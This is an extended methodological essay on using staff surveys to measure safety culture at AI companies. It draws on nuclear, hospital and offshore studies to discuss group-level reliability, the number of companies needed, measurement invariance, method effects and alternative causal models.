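| Score | F | Variation between plants | Reliability of an average of 46 people | Reliability of an average of 250 people |
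|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 3.71 | 6% | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Management commitment | 5.09 | 8% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Prioritizing safety | 3.17 | 5% | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Supervisor responsibility | 2.20 | 3% | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | 2.06 | 2% | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Personal responsibility | 1.42 | 1% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Reliability here means the share of variation in groups' averages that comes from real differences between groups rather than from which people happened to answer. Morrow and colleagues report that reliability exceeded 0.70, the usual standard, for the total score and four factors. The published F values imply that only the total score and management commitment clearly exceeded it, so the researchers may have calculated reliability differently.

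If AI companies differed as much as nuclear plants do, 250 respondents per company would be enough to rank the companies fairly reliably on most topics. AI companies might differ more, since American nuclear plants share a regulator and an industry body, which probably makes them more alike than most organisations. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.31 for safety climate across 33 organisations, and 0.15 for production pressure.

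Teams inside one organisation often differ more than the plants did. Vogus and Sutcliffe found that 20% of the variation in safety organizing was between hospital units. *Patient safety culture lives in departments and wards* (Deilkås and Hofoss, 2010) analysed Safety Attitudes Questionnaire answers from 1,306 clinical staff at one Norwegian university hospital. It divided the variation in answers into three levels: individuals, 45 wards and similar units, and the 10 departments that contained them.

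| Dimension | Between wards | Between departments |
|---|---|---|
| Unit management | 13% | 7% |
| Teamwork climate | 14% | 5% |
| Safety climate | 9% | 5% |
| Working conditions | 5% | 9% |
| Hospital management | 3% | 4% |
| Stress recognition | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Ratings of unit management varied the most between groups, and ratings of hospital management varied much less. But in the nuclear survey, ratings of management commitment varied more between plants than ratings of supervisors did. This makes sense because top management differs between plants but not between wards. An AI company that compares its own teams will probably learn more about psychological safety than about leadership commitment, while a comparison of companies may show more about leadership commitment.

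So little of the variation in the nuclear data lay between plants that differences between plants can hardly have affected the factors found among individuals. Suppose that 6% of the variation in two scores is between plants and that the scores correlate at 0.5 among staff at the same plant. The correlation across all respondents would then be 0.47 if the plants' averages on the two scores were uncorrelated and 0.53 if they were perfectly correlated. This counts against one explanation Koves raised for the less clear factors at AREVA, which was that its staff all worked for a single organisation.

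Grouping reduces the precision of averages much more than that of factor correlations. If 250 respondents work in teams of 10, and 10% of the variation lies between teams (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), their average is only as precise as one from about 130 independent respondents. Statisticians call the ratio of the two numbers, here 1.9, the design effect. It is smaller for factor correlations because it depends roughly on the square of the intraclass correlation.

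### Whether the structure changes between levels

Sorra and Dyer provide the largest comparison of levels for a safety culture survey. In their American hospital data, correlations between the survey's 12 dimensions averaged 0.42 among individuals, 0.50 among units and 0.56 among hospitals. Random error is a simpler explanation for this rise than topics merging at higher levels. Individual scores contain a lot of random error, and averaging over many people removes most of it. The dimensions had an average alpha of 0.77, so correcting the individual correlations for random error raises their average to about 0.55, close to the 0.56 for hospitals.

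Some pairs do change after this correction.

| Pair of dimensions | Individuals, corrected | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Teamwork across units and handoffs | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Hospital management and openness | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Handoffs and openness | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Handoffs and response to error | 0.42 | 0.55 |

With 331 hospitals, each hospital figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so the last two differences, though modest, are probably not just chance. For these dimensions, the structure among individuals is a reasonable first guess at the structure among hospitals, but not a substitute for measuring it.

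Alsalem and colleagues report that the factor model of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire fit well within clinical areas (SRMR = 0.04) but poorly between them (SRMR = 0.17), where the usual upper limit is 0.08. Sampling error inflates the between-area figure, because there are always far fewer areas than people. Even so, a company couldn't use a good fit among individuals to justify comparing its departments on the questionnaire's six dimensions.

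In the nuclear survey, the plants' averages on management commitment and willingness to raise concerns correlated at 0.81. This figure is distorted because about half the variation in the averages for willingness to raise concerns came from which 46 people answered at each plant. If the two scores correlate at between 0.5 and 0.75 among colleagues at the same plant, the corrected correlation between plants is roughly 0.9 to 1. Plants with committed managers would then almost always be plants where people speak up, even though Koves found that staff answered the two sets of items differently enough to produce separate factors.

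### Why six companies are too few

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey covers six companies. Even if all six ran the 16-item survey with thousands of respondents each, and their averages were almost free of error, those averages would not be enough to identify a factor structure between companies.

With two companies, every pair of topics correlates at exactly 1 or −1 unless the companies tie, because two points always lie on a line. Six companies give six points, which span at most five dimensions, however many items or respondents the survey has. The correlation matrix of the 16 averages therefore has at most five eigenvalues above zero. These add up to 16 and average at least 3.2, so Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, would keep several factors even if the averages were random numbers.

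Even a single correlation is imprecise with so few companies. If leadership commitment and willingness to delay correlated at 0.8 across six companies, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.98. This interval treats the six as a sample of possible AI companies. Someone describing only these six doesn't need it, but also can't tell whether the correlation reflects a lasting connection between the two topics or a coincidence.

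Meuleman and Billiet simulated surveys to find out how many groups a two-level model needs. Their model had one factor with four items at each level. The groups were countries, with an average of 1,755 respondents each. The table gives the results for the between-group loadings.

| Groups | Loadings too low by | Standard errors too low by | 95% intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
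| 20 | 6.6% | 15.0% | 84% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 7.7% | 89% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 5.2% | 91% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 3.7% | 93% |

They conclude that 40 groups could be enough for a simple factor structure. Estimating how strongly a group characteristic affects the factor takes at least 60 groups if the effect is large, and over 100 if it is small. With 20 groups, tests for a nonexistent effect were significant 16% of the time instead of 5%. Increasing the average group size from 585 people to 2,925 made no appreciable difference, and neither did a higher intraclass correlation. Hox, Maas and Brinkhuis (2010), in *The effect of estimation method and sample size*, also found that the intraclass correlation had no effect and that the within-group part of the model caused no problems.

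Other simulations also found larger errors in estimates between groups than within them. *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026) estimates indirect effects rather than factor loadings. With 15 groups, the typical error was 0.25 between groups and 0.03 within them. With 60 groups, it was 0.12 between groups and 0.02 within them.

Bayesian estimation reduces the number of groups required. *How few countries will do?* (2012) reran Meuleman and Billiet's simulation with it and found that about 20 groups were enough. The example has only six companies, so a Bayesian result would depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

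These numbers are for one factor, and a safety survey with four factors would need more groups. *Validity and reliability of measures to assess constructs from the inner setting* used data from 51 clinics, one more than the minimum of 50 that it cites. It first fitted a separate model for each scale, to avoid estimating too many values from so few clinics, and then tested only selected pairs of scales together.

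### Thirteen offshore installations

This limit has already affected research in the offshore oil industry. *Safety climate, safety management practice and safety performance in offshore environments* (Mearns, Whitaker and Flin, 2003) surveyed staff on 13 installations in each of two years. In one year 682 people responded and in the other 806, or about 50 to 60 per installation, which is slightly more than in the nuclear survey. Nine installations took part in both years, so the second year added only four new ones.

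Mearns and colleagues report associations between some climate scales and official accident statistics. Morrow and colleagues, however, say that the study's correlations between installations' climate scores and accident rates were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. They attribute this to low statistical power, since the study covered only 13 installations. A correlation across 13 groups must exceed 0.55 to be significant. In reviews that Morrow and colleagues cite, the average correlation between safety climate and accidents ranges from 0.22 to 0.39. Even if the true correlation were 0.39, a study of 13 installations would have only about a 25% chance of detecting it.

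Adding more workers on the same installations would have helped only a little. *Health and well-being in the offshore environment* describes a later survey that reached about 2,000 employees on 31 installations. Having that many installations would raise the chance of detecting the same correlation to about 60%, but 31 is still fewer than the 40 groups that Meuleman and Billiet suggest for even a simple factor structure.

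AI companies can't solve the problem by repeating the survey every year, because a company's averages in consecutive years are not independent. They could use smaller groups instead. If each of the six companies had 10 departments, researchers would have 60 groups and could study how departments differ within companies. They could learn, for example, whether departments with high psychological safety also expect more willingness to delay, but not whether companies with high psychological safety do.

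### Comparing companies' averages

A regulator may care less about the structure between companies than about which company scores higher on a given topic. Six companies, or even two, are enough for that, provided the items work in the same way at each one. This condition is measurement invariance, and it concerns three parts of the factor model. The first two are the pattern of items and factors, and the loadings. The third is the intercept, which is the answer an item would get, on average, from people at a fixed reference point on the factor. An answer is then

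answer = intercept + loading × factor + error

| Condition | Usual name | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The same items belong to the same factors | Configural invariance | Saying that staff at both companies distinguish the same topics |
| Loadings are also equal | Metric invariance | Comparing how factors are related at each company |
| Intercepts are also equal | Scalar invariance | Comparing the companies' average positions on a factor |

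Rollenhagen and colleagues found that their six factors also fitted two other Swedish plants, which supports only the first condition. Company averages can mislead even when the first two conditions hold.

Suppose that staff at Company A and Company B have the same level of psychological safety, and that a survey measures it with four items, each with a loading of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1. After a leak, Company B stopped most staff from posting about unreleased models in company-wide channels. Because of this rule, fewer staff at Company B agree with the item about posting, even though they are no more afraid than staff at Company A.

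| Item | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| I can question a safety result in my team. | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| I can admit a mistake in safety work. | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| I can raise a safety concern with my manager. | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| I can post a safety concern in a company-wide channel. | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 |

With 250 respondents at each company, the gap of 0.2 is about 2.8 standard errors, so it would be highly significant in an ordinary test. More respondents would make the false difference look more certain. The restriction may itself be bad for safety, but it is a policy, and the company should report it as a policy rather than as a lower level of psychological safety.

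### Testing for invariance

Analysts usually fit a series of models. The first gives both companies the same factor pattern but lets their loadings and intercepts differ. The second requires equal loadings, and the third also requires equal intercepts. For the 16-item survey and two companies, each step adds 12 degrees of freedom, and analysts reject the added condition if chi-square rises by more than 21.0. Many researchers look at changes in fit indices instead. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), for example, accepts each condition if the models fit well and the CFI, RMSEA and SRMR change by no more than 0.01.

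Researchers do run such tests on groups of the size an AI developer might have. *The Effect of Design Thinking on Creative & Innovation Processes* (2026) compared 230 students with 245 professionals. How much these tests can detect depends on the survey. For the 16-item survey with loadings of 0.7 and factor correlations of 0.8, approximate calculations give the following:

- To have an 80% chance of detecting one unequal intercept, the difference must be about 0.34 points with 200 respondents per company, 0.31 with 250 and 0.28 with 300.
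- If one item had a loading of 0.7 at one company and 0.5 at the other, the test with 250 respondents per company would detect it only about a quarter of the time.
- The CFI would not fall by 0.01 until one intercept differed by about 0.42 points, however many people answered.

The test would therefore almost certainly detect the difference of 0.8 on the item about company-wide channels. An undetected difference of 0.3 on one item would shift a four-item average by less than 0.08 points, which seldom matters. With 250 people per company, however, a non-significant result is poor evidence that the loadings are equal.

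Even a very large sample doesn't help if the intercepts of all four items on a topic differ between groups by the same amount. This could happen if people at one company chose "strongly agree" more readily than people elsewhere who held the same views. The model would treat the shift as a real difference in psychological safety, and the answers to those items couldn't reveal the error.

### When some items differ

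Full invariance is often too much to expect. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) describes partial invariance as the likely case, with only some of the values differing between groups. The analyst can then let the problem items have different intercepts and compare companies using the remaining items, called anchor items. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) treats this as sufficient for comparing groups' averages. Meuleman and Billiet took a similar approach to four items on immigration in 21 European countries. They had to relax three conditions, all for the same item in Hungary or Denmark, and relied on the other three items.

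In the example, using the first three items as anchors correctly shows no difference between the companies. But the survey responses would fit equally well if only the fourth item were sound, Company B had much lower psychological safety, and something else had raised its scores on the other three items. The analyst prefers the first explanation because it requires one odd item rather than three. Knowing about the leak and the new policy would be better evidence than the number of odd items.

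The alignment method automates this preference. It starts from the model with separate loadings and intercepts and looks for the factor averages and variances that make them as similar as possible across companies. It tends to produce a few large differences rather than many small ones. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) used alignment when equal intercepts did not hold across countries and its partial model failed to converge. The method suits comparisons of many groups, where choosing anchor items by hand would be laborious.

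Alignment still depends on most items being comparable. If two of the four items had lower intercepts at Company B, there would be no majority of comparable items. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), which proposes a rival method, criticises alignment for needing a stronger assumption of this kind than its own method does, and for not directly estimating the size of each item's bias. An AI developer would want that estimate because it shows which question to rewrite.

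### Researchers, engineers, product and policy staff

Items can also work differently for people in different jobs at the same company. The item on computing power for safety teams could have a different loading among safety staff, who know the answer, than among product managers, who mostly have to guess. Policy staff who negotiate with governments might read "safety" as misuse or national security, while researchers might read it as losing control of a model. The two groups' averages could then differ because they interpreted the word differently.

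Recent reporting gives some reason to expect such groups. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers at OpenAI and other companies who have openly challenged their executives, and reports that more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 employees and has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture, so its early staff may answer differently from recent hires. Neither article measures how common these views are or can show whether survey items mean the same thing to each group.

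Differences between subgroups' averages can change the factor correlations for the whole company. Suppose that half the respondents are researchers and half are product staff, and that leadership commitment and psychological safety correlate at 0.5 within each group. If researchers average one standard deviation lower than product staff on both, the correlation across the company is 0.6. If they average one standard deviation lower on leadership commitment but one higher on psychological safety, the correlation is 0.2. The company might then conclude, wrongly for both groups, that staff see the two topics as almost unrelated.

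Analysing deviations from each group's average removes this distortion. It doesn't require invariance of intercepts, although comparing the groups' averages does. Haugen and colleagues found that average scores in the operating theatres they studied ranged from 2.80 to 3.55 out of 5 across five professions. That gap could reflect real differences in what nurses and surgeons experience, or in how they understood the questions. Testing for invariance would help separate the two.

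A single AI company would struggle to run that test. If it had 250 respondents spread evenly over four jobs, each job would have about 60, and the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two jobs in one item's intercept only if that difference were more than 0.6 points. Four companies with 250 respondents each could combine their answers and have about 250 people in each job. They would first need to subtract each company's average, so that differences between companies were not mistaken for differences between jobs when a job was more common at one company. The combined data could then test whether items work the same way for researchers and product staff, but four companies are far too few to show how topics are related between companies.

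## Factors produced by wording, mood and fear

Answers to two survey items can correlate because of how the questions are asked or how people respond, even if staff see the two topics as unrelated. Researchers call this a method effect. Method effects can merge distinct topics into one factor or create factors that match nothing in the company. A larger sample does not help, because it contains the same effects.

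### General liking and passing moods

An engineer who loves working at an AI company may rate it highly on everything, including matters they know little about. This halo effect raises correlations among all items. Beliefs about which qualities go together also raise correlations. For example, someone who thinks good leaders create open teams may rate openness highly mainly because they admire the chief executive.

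Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2023), in *Common Method Bias*, summarise seven analyses of studies that measured several constructs by several methods. On average, the constructs accounted for 41% of the variation in the measures and the methods for 24%. Suppose a safety survey had the same split, and the 24% came from a halo that affected every item equally. If two topics truly correlated at 0.5:

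- Items on the same topic would correlate at 0.41 + 0.24 = 0.65.
- Items on different topics would correlate at (0.5 × 0.41) + 0.24 = 0.445.
- The apparent factor correlation would be 0.445 / 0.65 = 0.68.

Two topics with no true relationship would appear to correlate at 0.37. These figures are rough, because method effects are stronger for some items than for others and the 24% includes more than halo.

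Podsakoff and colleagues also compared correlations from 59 meta-analyses. Two favourable qualities, such as job satisfaction and helpfulness, correlated 1.65 times as strongly on average when the same person rated both as when different people did. For an unfavourable quality paired with a favourable outcome, the ratio was 2.51. Bias does not explain all of this gap. People cannot see their colleagues' attitudes directly, so correlations between different people's ratings are probably too low.

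Passing moods seem to matter less. Correlations between favourable qualities were only 1.21 times as strong when people rated both on the same occasion as when they rated them at different times. Surveying people twice usually removes the effect of a bad mood, but not that of loyalty to the company. However, the questionnaire itself can affect mood. In one study that Podsakoff and colleagues cite, ratings of how favourable an outcome was and how fair it was correlated at 0.10 when the questions appeared among positive items and at 0.50 when they appeared among negative ones. A developer should therefore avoid opening its safety survey with a page of negative items about management.

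Asking about leadership and delay in surveys a month apart would reduce the effect of mood, but the halo would remain and some people would skip the second survey. To correct for halo, the developer could add items on liking the company, such as whether the respondent would recommend it to a friend, and remove the part of the safety answers that those items predict. But people may like the company because it takes safety seriously, and the correction would then remove part of what the developer wanted to measure.

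### Fear of reprisal

Staff who suspect that managers can trace their answers may rate everything more favourably than they honestly would. In the 16-item survey with true factor correlations of 0.5, for example, 20% of staff might raise every rating by two standard deviations out of caution.

1. Among honest answers, two items have a covariance of 0.49 if they are on the same topic and 0.245 if they are not.
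2. A shift that 20% of people make and 80% do not has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 2² = 0.64. Because the shift is the same for every item, it adds 0.64 to every covariance.
3. The covariances become 1.13 and 0.885.
4. All items have equal loadings, so the apparent factor correlation is 0.885 / 1.13 = 0.78.

| Shift among cautious staff | Apparent factor correlation | Apparent loading | Reliability of a four-item score |
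|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| One standard deviation | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Two standard deviations | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Fear raises the survey's loadings and reliability, which count as improvements by the usual standards, and a model with four correlated factors still fits perfectly. But a factor correlation of 0.78 is close to the level at which the developer learned almost nothing extra from a separate delay score.

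The calculation assumes that the shift fits within the scale. On a five-point scale with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, adding two points would put the average cautious employee above the maximum score. If cautious staff instead gave every item a 5, the apparent correlation would be 0.74.

It also assumes that cautious staff have the same range of opinions as everybody else, which is doubtful, since critics have more to fear. If cautious staff would honestly rate every item one standard deviation below their colleagues, an honest survey would give a factor correlation of 0.62, because the same people would rate every item low. If caution then raised their ratings by one standard deviation, they would look like their colleagues and the correlation would fall to 0.50, so fear can hide a general opinion as well as create one.

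The calculation assumes that people are equally cautious about every topic. If they raised their ratings by two standard deviations only for leadership commitment and willingness to delay, those two topics would correlate at 0.78, while each would correlate at 0.33 with psychological safety and deference to expertise. The developer might conclude that staff see willingness to delay as part of leadership commitment, when they are only more nervous about criticising executives than teammates.

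When the model includes a method factor, the estimated factor correlation depends on how much variance the analyst attributes to caution. In the two-standard-deviation example, attributing a variance of m to caution gives a correlation of (0.885 − m) / (1.13 − m). This is 0.78 when m is 0, the true value of 0.5 when m is 0.64, and zero when m is 0.885. All three versions fit equally well, so the analyst needs other evidence to choose m.

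The most common statistical check, Harman's single-factor test, is no better. It flags a survey if one factor accounts for more than half of the variance. With a shift of one standard deviation, the first component accounts for 43%, so the survey passes. An honest survey of staff who really held a single opinion would fail, because the first component would account for 52%.

Having an outside organisation run the survey anonymously addresses staff's fear of answering candidly, but it does not reduce halo effects. Podsakoff and colleagues also cite evidence that complete anonymity can make people answer less carefully, and researchers cannot match anonymous answers to later surveys unless respondents use a code.

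A developer could measure the effect of fear on answers by randomly assigning half its staff to a survey run by the company and half to one run by an outsider. If the outsider removed all fear, a shift of two standard deviations among 20% of staff would produce a gap of 0.4 standard deviations between the halves' averages. With 125 people in each half, that is about 3.3 standard errors for one topic. A shift of one standard deviation would produce a gap of 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline. If staff distrusted both surveys equally, the comparison would not detect the effect.

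### Reverse-worded items and careless answers

Some people tend to agree with any survey item. Designers often counter this by wording half the items negatively, as in "People here get into trouble for questioning safety results", and reversing their scores. Someone who agrees with everything then scores in the middle. Balanced wording also makes a method factor easier to identify, because a habit of agreeing pushes the two kinds of item in opposite directions after scoring. It does not help with fear or halo, since a cautious or loyal employee will agree with the positive items and disagree with the negative ones.

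Negatively worded items often form a factor of their own. Arias and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, gave 610 people an established scale with four items stating that people can change their intelligence and four stating that they can't. A model with one factor for each kind of wording fit better than a one-factor model (RMSEA of 0.030 against 0.118). But the two factors correlated at 0.94, and inconsistent answers to the two kinds of wording explained only 3% of the common variance, which suggests that the scale mostly measures one thing.

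Careless respondents can make this false factor much stronger. Suppose half the items in the 16-item survey are reversed, and 10% of staff pick one of the five answers at random and give it for every item. If the other staff average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, two items on different topics with the same kind of wording will correlate at 0.38, while two on the same topic with opposite wording will correlate at only 0.22. The items would then group more by wording than by topic.

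Staff who answer each question at random can make factors look more strongly correlated than they are. If 10% of staff do this and the rest average 4, the random answers average 3, so these people tend to score lower than their colleagues on every topic. A true factor correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.58.

Warning people that some items are negative reduces but does not eliminate careless answers, according to research that Podsakoff and colleagues cite. Researchers can also identify and remove careless respondents. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, excluded 83 of 470 paid online respondents (18%) for signs such as contradictory answers or an average of under two seconds per item. Their stricter preregistered rules would have left only 136 people. The choice of rules hardly affected their results for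 items, but a developer with 250 respondents would have too few left if it lost two thirds of them.

Attention checks, such as an item that tells people to select "disagree", have lost some of their value because AI agents can pass them. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, cite an experiment in which an agent passed 99.8% of such checks. Staff at AI companies are unusually well placed to have an agent complete a tedious survey for them.

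The order of items also affects their correlations. Podsakoff and colleagues report an experiment in which similar items correlated at 0.35 when they were at least six places apart and at 0.62 when they were adjacent. Suppose staff held a single opinion of safety and every pair of items correlated at 0.35 without order effects. If grouping the items by topic raised all the correlations within the four topics to 0.62, the topics would appear to be separate factors with correlations of 0.56. This case is extreme, because not all items in a block are adjacent, but the topics could look distinct just because they were on different pages. Shuffling the items for each respondent avoids this but lowers loadings and reliability.

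### Correlations predicted from wording alone

Items can also correlate because they have similar meanings. Someone who agrees that leaders put safety first would find it hard to disagree that leaders care about safety, whatever they have seen at work. In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) used two text-analysis programs to estimate how similar in meaning each pair of survey items was. One program inferred word meanings from newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and the other used a lexical database. The researchers then tested how well these estimates accounted for the correlations in people's answers.

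| Respondents | Subject of the survey | Variance in item correlations explained by meaning | With knowledge of each item's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,649 staff of a financial company | Leadership and its outcomes | 79% | 86% |
| 255 staff of a government research agency | Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 53% | 68% |
| 981 employees of Norway's armed forces | Leadership, job attitudes and work outcomes | 47% | 87% |
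| 5,332 business students | Personality | 0.4% | – |

The highest figures probably overstate how much wording can explain. The programs could not distinguish "It is raining" from "It is not raining", so for the leadership questionnaire the researchers used theory to decide which pairs of items should correlate negatively. They correctly identified 255 of the 264 pairs that did. They also fitted their equations to the same answers they were explaining. The figures in the last column also draw on how the questionnaire's designers grouped the items, which is not the same as the items' meaning.

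People also made distinctions that the wording did not predict. In the armed forces, leadership items correlated with each other at 0.43 on average, compared with 0.31 predicted from the items' meaning. They correlated with outcomes such as work effort at 0.16, compared with a predicted 0.27.

Language models now predict the correlations between survey items from their wording more accurately. Hommel and Arslan trained one on published survey data, then collected new answers to 246 items from 387 people. Its predictions correlated at 0.59 with the observed correlations between items, and at 0.84 with those between whole scales. The item-level figure was 0.75 for occupational psychology, the field closest to safety surveys, but only 0.34 for attitude items.

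Yanitski and Westbury ran a factor analysis without respondents. A language model turned each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for items with similar meanings, and the analysis used these similarities in place of correlations between answers. They compared the results for 50 personality items with the answers of 874,434 people. The similarities correlated at 0.46 with the correlations in the answers. On a scale where 1 means identical, the match between the two sets of factors ranged from 0.92 for openness to 0.52 for agreeableness. The method handled reversed items poorly, because the embeddings of opposite statements about one trait were about as similar (0.58) as those of statements about different traits (0.57). *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports closer agreement for a questionnaire on values.

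Arnulf and colleagues think the structure of many organisational surveys largely follows from language, and that factor analysis does not reveal this. In their data, factor models generally fitted better where the meaning of the items explained more of the correlations between them. On this view, if a developer finds that leadership and delay merge into one factor, the result may reflect the wording of the items more than the views of its staff. The average scores would still be informative, because the theory concerns relations between items and not how high people rate them, as *Culture Blind Leadership Research* points out.

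Accurate predictions from text do not prove that survey answers merely reflect wording. Training on real survey answers raised the score of Hommel and Arslan's model for items from 0.33 to 0.59. Much of its accuracy therefore came from learning how people respond. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), language models reproduced the correlations between psychological scales with an R² above 0.89, well beyond what similarity of meaning could achieve. The models have apparently learned which traits tend to occur together in people. Meaning is also hard to separate from fact. The phrase "commitment to safety" suggests both funding and patience partly because leaders who provide one often provide the other.

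The predictions are more useful as a baseline. Before surveying anyone, a developer could use them to find and rewrite items that nearly repeat each other. Afterwards, it could focus on where the answers differ from the predictions. Yanitski and Westbury describe a Japanese study of psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording, probably because the same people tend to have both. If items about funding and delay correlated more strongly than predicted from their wording, one possible reason would be that the same executive controls both.

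The baseline is too imprecise to determine the number of factors. Hommel and Arslan's predictions for pairs of scales had a typical error of 0.16, and a larger one for moderate correlations. In the 16-item example, factor correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 produce score correlations of 0.40 and 0.63, so a prediction between those two values would not show which factor correlation is right. Rejecting a structure because the wording does not support it is also risky. Yanitski and Westbury cite a comparison with 31,697 people's answers in which about half of the models that failed to fit the wording did fit the answers.

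### Good statistics from meaningless items

Arias and colleagues summarise three 2017 studies in which Andrew Maul removed the meaning from survey items. In the first, he gave 400 people a scale on whether intelligence can change, but with the invented word "gavagai" in place of "intelligence".

| What people rated | Factors | Share of common variance | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about "gavagai" | 2 | 99% | 0.91 |
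| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 1 | 92% | 0.96 |
| Item numbers with no text | 1 | 98% | 0.96 |

Scores on the gavagai items also correlated at 0.41 with scores on the real scale, which researchers would normally count as evidence of validity. Maul concluded that researchers should expect favourable statistics from survey answers by default, and should not treat them as evidence that a survey measures anything.

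Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017) argue in *How to Measure Nothing* that this goes too far. Maul's items were almost interchangeable, so each person would naturally give similar answers to all of them. Researchers usually have to work hard to get good statistics from items with different content. People may also have supplied their own meaning for "gavagai".

Arias and colleagues tested this by repeating the first study and asking participants what they had taken the word to mean. Of 610 people, 81% had given it a meaning, such as personality or intelligence, and their answers formed one factor. Among the 114 who had not, alpha was only 0.55, and the positive and negative items split into two factors. Inconsistent responses to the two kinds of wording explained 69% of the common variance in this group, compared with 3% on the real scale. This is strong evidence that wording factors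 distort results most when people don't understand the items.

In their second, less reassuring study, they asked 548 people how well seven invented adjectives, such as "channed" and "leuter", described them. A single factor fitted the answers almost perfectly (CFI 0.99, RMSEA 0.02), and better than it fitted answers about seven real adjectives describing extraversion (CFI 0.85, RMSEA 0.15). Further analysis of the answers about invented words suggested three types of respondent rather than an underlying trait: those who chose the midpoint, those who disagreed with everything and those who answered more or less at random. Answers to seven real statements with unrelated content showed no factor, as Rhemtulla and colleagues would expect.

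Policy staff and researchers at an AI developer could easily understand "safety" differently, and four survey items that repeat the word would probably still have a high Cronbach's alpha. Asking a sample of staff to explain in their own words what each item means would expose the problem. This takes time and is not anonymous, but it requires only a few people.

### Evidence from outside the questionnaire

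Rhemtulla and colleagues take Maul's findings as a reason to check self-reports against behaviour. An AI developer has suitable records, such as how many safety concerns staff filed, how long managers took to respond, and how often a release went ahead with an unfinished evaluation. If delay scores predicted such releases better than leadership scores did, halo would be an unlikely explanation.

Records cannot replace a survey question on whether people feel safe to speak, because a team that files no concerns may have no problems or may be afraid to mention them. Podsakoff and colleagues add that companies are often unwilling to share such data, and that observers cannot reliably infer what people think from what they do.

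Another approach is to have different people rate each topic. In one study cited by Podsakoff and colleagues, researchers divided each work unit into seven groups, and each group rated one of seven dimensions of climate. This prevents one person's halo, mood or caution from creating a correlation between two dimensions. But the method gives correlations only between teams, and it needs large teams. If a team of 12 split four topics between its members, three people would rate each one. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the reliability of their average would be 0.25, so most of the differences between teams would reflect who happened to answer. Departments of 60 would raise the reliability to about 0.63, but few companies have enough departments of that size to estimate a factor structure.

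## What a well-fitting model does and does not establish

Even if an AI developer writes good survey items and its staff answer honestly, a well-fitting factor model shows only that the model can reproduce the correlations among the answers. Other explanations may reproduce them just as well and can lead to different advice about how to improve safety.

### Four explanations for the same correlations

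Factor analysis assumes that answers to related survey questions have a common cause. At an AI developer, this might be the chief executive's priorities, which could affect what leaders fund, how they treat people who object, whose judgement they follow and whether they postpone releases. If so, a new reporting channel might make it safer to speak up, but the other areas would not improve until the priorities changed.

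The topics could instead form a causal chain, in which leaders' conduct makes it safe for staff to speak, and colleagues can then defer to an engineer's expertise because the engineer speaks up. If so, a company should start by improving its leaders' conduct and could expect the other topics to improve as a result.

In a network, the topics reinforce one another. *What is the p-factor of psychopathology?* (Van Bork, Epskamp and colleagues, 2017) compares this to a lake. Clean water supports more life, and more life keeps the water clean, so the two go together even though no hidden "lake health" causes both. Similarly, a team that avoids a bad release because somebody spoke up may listen more readily next time. *Safety Culture* (Bisbey and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 model in which the elements of safety culture influence one another in cycles. On this account, a company could start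 with whichever practice is easiest to change.

Finally, safety culture could be a composite, meaning the sum of several components. *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) gives the example of overall job satisfaction calculated from satisfaction with pay, colleagues, supervisors and so on. The components need not correlate. Leaving out willingness to delay would change what "safety culture" meant, whereas if safety culture were a common cause of the components, it would only remove one indicator.

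Researchers call the common-cause account reflective, the composite account formative and the network account reciprocal. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) reviews how closely the statistical models behind these accounts are related, and recommends distinguishing a statistical model from a theory of what produces the data.

### An example with three topics

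Suppose that leadership commitment, psychological safety and deference to expertise all correlate at 0.5 with one another once random error is removed. Each account can reproduce these correlations exactly:

- **Common cause:** each topic has a loading of 0.707 on one factor, and 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5.
- **Chain:** a one-point rise in leadership commitment raises psychological safety by 0.5. A one-point rise in either of these raises deference by 0.33 if the other stays the same.
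- **Network:** each topic equals 0.2 times the sum of the other two, plus an independent influence with a variance of 0.72.
- **Composite:** safety culture is the sum of the three topics, and the account takes their correlations as given.

These accounts predict the same correlations, so no number of respondents could distinguish between them. As Edwards points out, a one-factor model with three measures always fits perfectly, so its fit is not evidence of a common cause.

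The chain in this example includes a direct effect of leadership on deference. A stricter version, in which leadership affects deference only through psychological safety, predicts a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between leadership and deference. A correlation of 0.5 would refute this version, but a correlation of 0.25 would not prove it. *Generalized Network Psychometrics* (2016) notes that the same pattern arises when the middle variable causes both of the others. For example, psychological safety might increase deference to expertise and also make leaders look more committed.

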